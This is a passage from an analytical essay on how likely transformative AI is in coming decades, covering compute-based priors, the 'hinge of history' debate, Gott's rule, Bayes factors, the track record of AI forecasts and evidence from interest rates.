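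Davidson's data on computation end in 2020, and growth since then has been faster than in his cautious case. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, the sum that the cautious case allowed for 2036. Suppose the largest amount of computation has grown fourfold a year since 2020, which is roughly what Davidson's figures for spending in the 2010s and for falling prices would imply. Six years at that rate make 12 doublings, which count as about 40 more ordinary years of failure. If the pace holds until 2036, there will be 20 further doublings, and the chance of AGI by then is about 11%. If spending stops rising now, so that only falling prices add computation, the chance is between 2% and 3%.

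Fourfold annual growth could not last until 2051, because it would multiply the computation by about 10^15. If it lasted five more years and computation then grew only because prices fell, the chance of AGI by 2051 would be about 10%, compared with 6% from counting years. The recent boom in computation therefore raises the estimate only if much of it is still to come. Growth that has already happened without producing AGI lowers the estimate slightly.

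These figures leave out everything AI systems have learned to do. The person in isolation would hear only that AGI had not arrived, in 2026 as in 1966, and would update by the same rule. In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. Systems have improved so much since then that the omission may now make the figures too low.

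Such evidence should be added only if the prior doesn't already include it. The version based on computation already includes the growth of computing power, so citing that growth as a further sign that AGI is near would count it twice. But for someone who starts from the 6% based on calendar years, it is still new evidence.

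## Is it suspicious to conclude that we live at an exceptional time?

The priors so far come from counting inventions, revolutions or years of failed research, but another argument doesn't depend on the history of technology. Humanity may last for a very large number of centuries, and only one of them can be the most important, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if that one were ours.

Karnofsky says this argument is close to his biggest reason for hesitating in the past. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on which ancestors count as human. If the future is about as long as the past, the chance that a given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

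### One person among trillions

The philosopher Derek Parfit believed that we live at "the hinge of history", a dangerous period that will decide how the future goes. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that this is probably false. He asks whether people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live. He defines a person's influence as how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or time now, rather than investing it for later.

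MacAskill begins with the self-sampling assumption, which says that before looking at the evidence, you should reason as if you were a random member of everyone who ever lives. If you live in Scotland, for example, your chance of being one of its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential people ever is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI, which few outsiders have examined closely, could provide evidence millions of times as strong as a good trial does.

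He also calls the conclusion "fishy", which is different from calling it unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet nobody who sees a jumbled order doubts it. If the cards come out in perfect order, people suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that would explain the order. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the decisive moment should suspect their own reasoning. People notice the events of their own time more easily than those of 1400 or 2400, and those who want more done about a danger have a motive to exaggerate it.

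More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The conquest unified China, but few people now would call it the turning point of human history. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a 2019 blog post that he later developed into the chapter, MacAskill lists other times that might have seemed decisive at the time, including the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars. He supposes that only one of the past hundred centuries gave people such strong-seeming evidence that they lived at a decisive time, which he considers a cautious assumption. Such evidence would then appear in at least 1% of centuries that are not decisive, so its Bayes factor, the amount by which it multiplies the odds, is at most 100. That would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000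 to only about 1 in 1,000.

### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned a similar idea into a forecasting rule in 1993. He named it after Copernicus, who removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, because it assumes that an observer's position is not special. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, explains the reasoning. Someone who comes across a thing at a random moment is 95% likely to arrive during the middle 95% of its existence. When this middle part begins, one fortieth of the total has passed, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. When it ends, the future is one thirty-ninth as long as the past. With 95% confidence, therefore,

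past ÷ 39 < future < past × 39

Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when Gott published the rule, so it predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Gott could narrow the range to between 226 and 2,796 days by using the constitution's term limits and the careers of earlier presidents, and Clinton served 2,795 more. The rule was also right about 295 of the 312 world leaders in office that day whose cases Gott could settle by 2003, about 95%.

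Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, finds "a grain of truth" in the rule but denies that it has the universal predictive power Gott claims. One limit, as in Clinton's case, is that the rule gives a very wide range that other information can improve. Gott also declines to apply it at weddings, because guests are there for a special moment, the beginning of a marriage. Someone thinking about AI only because it has suddenly become good enough to make the news may be in a similar position.

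The rule does not always favour familiar outcomes, either. If something has lasted p years, the rule implies that the chance of it ending within the next t years is t ÷ (p + t). Income in the leading economies has grown steadily for about 156 years, so the chance that this steady growth ends within 25 years is 25 ÷ 181, or 14%. The rule does not indicate whether it would end in stagnation or explosive growth.

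### A decisive event can happen only once

Ord objected to MacAskill's prior, arguing that it makes no sense to spread the probability evenly over all centuries when some events rule out later ones. Humanity can go extinct only once, and if one group took permanent control of the future, no other group could do so later. Suppose each century has a 10% chance of bringing such an event if none has happened yet. The first century then has a 10% chance of being the decisive one, the second 9% and the third 8.1%, with each later century less likely than the one before.

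Nobody knows how often decisive events happen, so Ord applied Laplace's rule of succession. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, apparently without a decisive event, which gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000. He preferred to count lives instead of years. By his estimate, about one in twenty of all people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century represents about a twentieth of human history measured in lives. That raises the chance to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with a slightly different starting assumption about the rate. A chance of 1 in 20 is 5,000 times MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000.

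MacAskill calls this proposal a red herring because its answer depends heavily on where the count begins, and because it would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past. Ord accepted that this was a problem. In its simplest form, his method gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event. MacAskill also objected that the first human, using the same method, would have estimated a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord replied that he would not use it for such cases when the total population is known, because one strong person does not prevent a stronger one from being born later. That distinction is fair, and MacAskill's objection does not refute Ord's main point. MacAskill agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he treats this as evidence to add to the prior instead of building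 it into the prior.

MacAskill's prior also depends on assuming a vast future. With a trillion trillion people to come, which he considers plausible if humanity settles other stars, it falls to 1 in a million trillion. But Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it, so Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, includes the possibility of extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. If they are, a million people are 1 in 7,700 of everyone who lives now or later. The prior is therefore at least a tenth of that, or 1 in 77,000, which is about thirteen trillion times MacAskill's figure.

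### Every long future makes us early

Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, admits that his view of this century sounds like a delusion of grandeur, but he argues that the alternatives are also strange. Even if people or their machines start spreading through the galaxy in 500 or 100,000 years instead of this century, we would still be living near the very beginning of a civilisation that could last for billions of years. On a timeline of the galaxy's whole history, the gap between this century and 100,000 years from now is less than a pixel wide.

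The remaining possibility is that nobody from Earth will ever settle the galaxy. Karnofsky thinks this is more likely than not, since space travel may prove too hard or humanity may destroy itself. But he thinks being nearly certain of this outcome would require wild confidence about the limits of technology or the choices people will make.

Buck Shlegeris argues in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* that the main surprise is being so early in human history. If about a tenth of all the people so far are alive today, living in the decisive century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion humans, so anyone who accepts that we are this early has already accepted most of the coincidence. Someone who finds our earliness too unlikely to believe should conclude that humanity has no long future, or that we are living in a simulation,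 rather than that early humans lack influence.

These replies rebut the general claim that nobody could be in such a special position, but they give much less support to a particular date. A hundred thousand years contain 4,000 periods of 25 years, and being early in that span is no reason to pick the next one. MacAskill gives much the same answer. He accepts that our time is unusual because everyone lives on one planet and because economic growth is too fast to last for thousands of years. But he thinks people in the next few centuries may be in the same position, and he expects them to know more than we do, just as we know more than educated Europeans in 1600, who believed in werewolves. If so, they could do more good with the same money.

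In his 2019 post, MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called that range made-up and unstable. Greg Lewis, who discussed the later chapter with him, objected that going from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000 already requires a Bayes factor of about 100,000, which MacAskill gets from informal arguments about growth and living on one planet. The two figures concern slightly different claims, one about people and one about centuries, but the objection is still a good one. If informal arguments can justify such a large update, he cannot dismiss the arguments about AI simply because they are informal.

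### How strong the evidence would have to be

Karnofsky accounts for our being early by assuming that a galaxy-wide civilisation will begin at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives this century a prior of 1 in 1,000. He puts the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15% to 30%. He starts from a two-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100. He sees at least a 50% chance that humans would soon afterwards stop being the main force in world events, which leaves about 33%. He then gives at least even odds that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy, which leaves about 17%.

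A prior of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. To reach his estimate, the evidence would need a Bayes factor between

(15 ÷ 85) × 999 ≈ 180 and (30 ÷ 70) × 999 ≈ 430

The other priors give very different requirements:

| Prior that this century is decisive | Bayes factor needed for 15% | Bayes factor needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (Ord, counting lives) | 3 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 (Karnofsky) | 180 | 430 |
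| 1 in 2,000 (Ord, counting centuries) | 350 | 860 |
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill, 2019) | 18,000 | 43,000 |

### A stranger's name

A Bayes factor of 430 is more than statisticians require for decisive evidence, but Mark Xu argues in *Strong Evidence is Common* that people meet far stronger evidence every day. When he told someone his name, they would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said "Mark Xu". At most about one person in a million has that name, so his answer had a Bayes factor of about 20 million. A claim with a low prior can therefore still become likely once there is evidence for it.

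Xu's answer was strong evidence because people with other names hardly ever say that they are called Mark Xu. A Bayes factor can be no larger than 1 divided by the false-alarm rate, which is how often the same evidence appears when the claim is false. For a factor of 180, the evidence must appear at most once in every 180 cases where the claim is false. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, gives the example of someone who says "no" when asked whether he is evil. His answer has a Bayes factor below 2, since an evil person would probably say no as well. A prediction by the head of an AI company that AI will transform the world is closer to this example than to Xu's, because he has reasons to make it whether or not it is true.

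One reader of Xu's post remarked that he would have been suspicious if Xu had given his name as Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister of Singapore. That name is rare too, but someone joking is much more likely to give it. Claims that we live in the most important century invite similar suspicion, because people have reasons to make them even when they are false.

Xu's example of stock trading is closer to forecasting than his example of a name is. He suggested that evidence of 200 to 1 might be enough to make someone 50% sure of being among the best 1% of traders, and that such evidence might be easy to get. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, replied that a strategy can do well for a year just because it suits the market at the time. He said that studies of hedge fund managers had found no correlation between their results over five years and their results the following year. Strong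 evidence is much harder to find about the future than about someone's name.

Another reader, Marcello Herreshoff, observed that strong evidence more often makes an improbable idea worth considering than it makes a plausible idea nearly certain. If one person in a thousand carries a perfectly forged licence, you can't be more than 99.9% sure of someone's name from their licence. This helps Karnofsky's argument, because he only needs to raise a small probability to 15% or 30%.

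MacAskill's limit of 100 on the Bayes factor would raise Karnofsky's prior to 9%, which is not far below Karnofsky's estimate. If ten of the past hundred centuries had seemed decisive to the people living in them, the limit would be 10 and the prior would rise to 1%. Both figures assume that our only evidence is a sense of living in momentous times. More specific evidence, such as seeing a machine do a scientist's whole job, could have a much lower false-alarm rate, because people in earlier periods like the Reformation may have felt that history was at a turning point but had never seen such a machine.

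### Great change in an ordinary century

The more centuries there are, the less likely it is that any particular one is the most important. This reasoning doesn't apply to the claim that a century will bring great change, because a thousand centuries could each transform the world. A very long future therefore doesn't make the next transformation any less likely. Someone in Manchester in 1800 may have been right to doubt that they were living in the most important century ever, but they would have been wrong to conclude that the world would stay agricultural.

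MacAskill's definition makes the difference even larger, because influence is not the same as change. In his 2019 post, he notes that the twentieth century could have been a bigger deal than the seventeenth even if one person could do more good in the seventeenth, when far fewer people were alive.

The better prior for great change is the rate of past transitions, which is between 0.5% and 8% per 25-year period. Karnofsky's forecasts imply about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2051. Moving from a prior of 0.5% to 35% requires a Bayes factor of about 107, but starting from 8% requires only about 6.

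The argument from typicality still matters to people who expect AI to settle the future permanently. MacAskill points out that some accounts of superintelligence imply that this is the most important time ever, because the first such machine would determine everything that follows. Anyone who finds this implausible has to doubt those accounts. But they can assign lower probabilities than Karnofsky does to what happens after transformative AI arrives, and still accept his two-in-three chance that it arrives by 2100.

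## How well have past predictions done, and what do forecasters expect now?

Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at two in three, but people disagree about how far to trust such forecasts. Doubters point to the AI pioneers who promised thinking machines by the 1980s, and believers point to the eminent scientists who dismissed atomic energy and flight.

### Famous mistakes

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1957 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

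Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed the early forecasts in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how extreme it was. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop is remembered as promising to solve AI in one summer, but it only expressed hope for a "significant advance" on at least one of several problems. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though Minsky later said he had been misquoted. After about 1973, few experts suggested that human-level AI might come soon. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs that followed a specialist's rules. So the complaint that researchers have been promising thinking machines for seventy years is unfair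 to most researchers in most of those years. It is fair to Simon, however, who was quoted accurately and was one of the leaders of the field.

Forecasts of an even larger transformation are older. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams started in 1904 from the doubling of coal output and extended the pattern to technology and later to human thought. He concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived after 2030.

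Scientists and inventors have also expected technologies to take far longer than they did. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and helped build the first reactor nine years later. Wilbur Wright admitted in 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903.

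These stories prove very little, because people remember them for being embarrassing. If experts dismissed 1,000 proposed inventions and were right 95% of the time, they would leave 50 foolish quotations. If they were right half the time, they would leave 500. Either number is enough to fill a book, so the existence of such a book is almost no evidence of how often experts are right (its Bayes factor is close to 1). Measuring forecasters' reliability requires collecting forecasts by a fixed rule and counting how many came true.

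### Counting hits and misses

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. All the predictions that had come due by 2012 were wrong. More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no sign of it. They reported that experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs, but Grace later found an error in the data behind that comparison.

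Other researchers have scored futurists on a wider range of subjects. Karnofsky paid the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions of three science-fiction writers. By its count, nearly half of Isaac Asimov's and Arthur C. Clarke's clear predictions came true, and about a third of Robert Heinlein's. Karnofsky concluded that futurists' record seemed fine. The programmer Dan Luu disagreed in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), partly because he thought the grading was too generous. He scored a different group of well-known futurists and found that most were right less than a tenth of the time.

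Scores for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions vary widely depending on the grader. Kurzweil gave himself 86% for his predictions about 2009. Volunteers whom Armstrong recruited rated about 42% of them true or mostly true, and Luu, working from an overlapping list, gave him 7%. Many of the predictions were vague enough to support any of these scores.

Luu's account of which futurists did well is more useful than his percentages. Those with the worst records applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. Those who did better knew the particular technology well and had learned from their earlier mistakes. Someone who extends one curve of AI progress to medicine, politics and the economy is using the approach that usually failed.

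### Tests with deadlines

A fairer test uses exact questions, written probabilities and a deadline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people answered such questions in a 2022 tournament. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well. The organisers asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025 and AI specialists gave 8.6%, but it happened in July 2025.

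On three other tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual results a 7% to 20% chance, and specialists had given them a 21% to 44% chance. Both groups expected less progress than occurred. Multiplying the ratios of the specialists' probabilities to the superforecasters' for all four questions gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in favour of the specialists' view of AI. That is far too high, because all four results came from the same improvement in language models. Counting them as one piece of evidence gives a factor between 2 and 4.

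By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions, covering weapons and energy as well as AI. On these, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group, and neither group did better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

People who follow AI closely have been more accurate over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, of AI scores on five tests at the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right for research-level mathematics (forecast 40%, actual 40.7%) and for machine-learning problems. It was too low for cybersecurity contests (62% against 82%) and using a computer (60% against 72.6%), and too high for fixing software faults (88% against 80.9%). Half of the forecasters expected machines to outdo human workers at everything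 by 2030. They were no more accurate than those who expected this later, so the test results give no reason to prefer either group's date.

Few people foresaw AI's progress in mathematics in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, and in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. A median of 2054 puts half the probability on earlier years, but if the chance was the same each year, only about 4% falls in the first 21 months.

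Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had put a similar question to a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. The median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium problems by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard exercises with known answers and making original discoveries.

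Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that the future pace would be halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread the early part of the curve. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and another doubling may later take it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%. Although Todd studies AI for a living, he showed the same exponential growth bias that Wagenaar and Sagaria measured in 1975.

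### Three forecasters who follow AI closely

Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 in the 2025 contest, works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a skilled person. At the time, the best system measured could complete tasks of about five hours. Her median prediction was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40.

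The next model came out in February and managed about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low, and she now guessed more than 100 hours. The 12-hour measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model. She relied more on the model's having solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that take people over eight hours. Ten months of the forecast period remained, so she was revising one forecast in light of another. Her original forecast was already higher than the long-run trend, which would have given slightly less than 20 hours.

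Daniel Kokotajlo, who criticised loose talk about the "outside view", has the best-known record of successful AI prediction. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. He expected $100 million training runs, American limits on exports of advanced chips, and systems that work through problems in written steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. Williams, who is sceptical of a rapid transformation, also thinks it has held up surprisingly well.

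Kokotajlo's earlier scenario is a single example, and people went back to it because it had turned out well. His next scenario, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test because readers knew about it from the start. He and several colleagues published it in April 2025, and it describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its numerical predictions with events and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The best AI score for fixing software faults in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they published each prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

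The heads of AI companies have missed more of their deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted one as correct, the Olympiad medal. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The site picks the loudest predictions, so its sample is somewhat skewed towards ones that later look foolish. Todd gives credit for predictions that come true late, and suggests that things the chief executives expect within six months have tended to take six to 18. Applying the same factor of up to three to Amodei's prediction of AI smarter than almost all humans by 2027 would move the date to as late as the end of 2033. That is only a rough guide, because Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

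These records are a reason to trust people who follow AI closely more than good general forecasters, at least about what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. They are also evidence against the view that progress will stop soon. They are much less useful for judging forecasts about 2040 or 2050, because no forecasts for those years can be checked yet.

### From test scores to social effects

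Forecasts of how AI will change society are harder to score, and there are few of them. The table includes two forecasts about climate technology because the same people made them in the 2022 tournament.

| What people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, yearly rate at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem, 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |
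| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 (superforecasters), $3.50 (specialists) | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024, in tonnes | 320,000 (superforecasters), 600,000 (specialists) | 10,000 |

The forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. The specialists were too optimistic about climate technology, in one case by a factor of 60. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about AI, but there their optimism made their forecasts more accurate. Specialists' optimism is therefore a poor guide unless we already know the kind of technology involved. Someone has to build and pay for carbon-capture plants, and much of what people expect from AI, such as robots and new medicines,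 also involves factories or trials.

The boldest predictions about jobs have mostly failed so far. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but radiologists still have jobs. Sam Altman expected AI agents to "join the workforce" in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger also counts as a miss. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was less accurate about society than about technology, since he wrongly expected propaganda and censorship by AI to have split the internet into rival territories by now.

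Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026, and it has had none. We can learn little about the long run from their success, because someone who thinks AI will never transform the economy and someone who expects it to do so in 2035 would both have made the same prediction for 2026.

In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters with the best short-term records disagreed about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the scored short-term questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100.

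In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would run at three times its earlier pace for two years before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI could outdo people at month-long research projects, they gave 20.5% and 18%, so the two groups nearly agreed about how such AI would affect AI research. They still disagreed widely about what would happen to the world. The experts gave a median chance of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, and the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when they were asked to suppose that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold.

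With 18 participants, the exact figures mean little. But careful forecasters differed by a factor of more than 36, which is too much to come from different readings of test scores. The experts mostly took the acceleration to imply human-level AI, which they expected to change energy use enormously. Many superforecasters thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent such a change. No scored forecast yet shows which group is right.

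### What forecasters expect now

Similar questions can get very different answers. In autumn 2023, AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered one of two questions, chosen at random. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The other estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and its combined forecast didn't reach a 50% chance until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should have been close. The 69-year gap suggests that most of these researchers had no settled view.

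| Who answered, and when | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| Other researchers in the same survey | Every occupation can be fully automated | 50% by 2116 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
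| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI's impact in 2040 is comparable to that of farming, or greater | 35% on average |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the eighth round of the survey that Murphy and colleagues introduced. A system counts as AGI if it is on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional. Multiplying the 80% by the chance of each date gives roughly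 a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The 2050 figure is close to the 35% by 2051 that Karnofsky's forecasts imply, although Karnofsky was forecasting a transformed world and the panel was forecasting only a capability.

The 35% for 2040 is harder to reconcile with these dates. Panel members rated AI's future importance on a scale where electricity is at level 8, farming at level 9 and the rise of human beings at level 10. On average, they gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Together, these imply a larger chance of an effect at least on the scale of farming by 2040 than of AGI by about the same date. A few very high answers raise an average more than a median, and some members may expect AI to matter that much without meeting the strict definition. Some may also have ticked a box marked "millennium" without working out what the world would look like.

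Karger and colleagues found that economists expect much less economic change, even if AI progresses rapidly. Both surveys came before the mathematical results of the autumn. The panel's experts had expected the longest task that AI could do with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. By 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR had measured 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its mind most sharply. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that an AI company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.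 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the boldest version of their own model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the versions of the model that fitted METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027 for AI that could replace a company's human researchers. This is weak support for such an early date, because the model had just failed badly and the remaining versions may have fitted for the wrong reasons. Simpler calculations that extend recent trends without the model gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several of those trends are short or depend on what staff at AI companies say about their own productivity. METR also said that the overall speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and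 colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This makes the assumption less safe, although support for a slowdown doesn't mean one will happen.

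Forethought reports that early in 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028, with an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050. By November he and his colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at these tasks before 2028. Forecasters on the public website Metaculus changed their estimates even more, but more slowly. Over five years, their average estimate of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds that every group brought its dates forward, but none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

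A good forecaster's future revisions should be unpredictable, because if you expect to give a claim a 60% probability next year, you should give it 60% now. When a whole field revises in one direction for years, its earlier forecasts probably took account of the evidence too slowly. Even so, the next revision may go the other way. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that in 2023 and 2024 forecasters moved their dates earlier, in 2025 they mostly moved them later, and in the first months of 2026 they moved them earlier again.

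### A test from interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might reveal what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to check in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023). A real interest rate is the rate after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. If many investors expected either outcome, they would save less and borrow more, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. In the standard formula,

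real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth of consumption

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they become richer. With impatience at 1%, no risk of extinction and γ equal to 1, growth of 2% implies a rate of 3%. Growth of 30% implies 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that real rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. Long-term rates were low when they wrote, and they concluded that markets gave very little chance to transformative AI within the next decade.

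The formula assumes that everyone is sure what will happen, and a modest probability has a much smaller effect. Suppose investors see a chance p that, by the time a bond pays out in T years, they will be dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. The bond is then worth at most a fraction p less to them today, which raises its yearly rate by no more than

−ln(1 − p) ÷ T

A 10% chance of transformation adds about 0.4 percentage points to the annual interest rate on a 25-year bond, and a 35% chance adds 1.7. On a ten-year bond, a 50% chance adds 6.9 points. The effects of government debt, central banks and an ageing population could easily mask a rise of 0.4 points, but not plausibly one of 6.9. Ordinary interest rates therefore show that investors don't share the AI Futures Project's expectations, but they are little evidence against a 10% chance of transformation within a generation.

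*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines how interest rates on American bonds changed around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors think a transformation more likely, long-term rates should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, including extinction and an end to scarcity.

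There were only a few releases, however, and other economic news moved bonds in the same weeks. Investors also knew that new models were coming, so an impressive model that was slightly worse than they had hoped could lower their expectations, much as a company's shares can fall on the day it reports a record profit.

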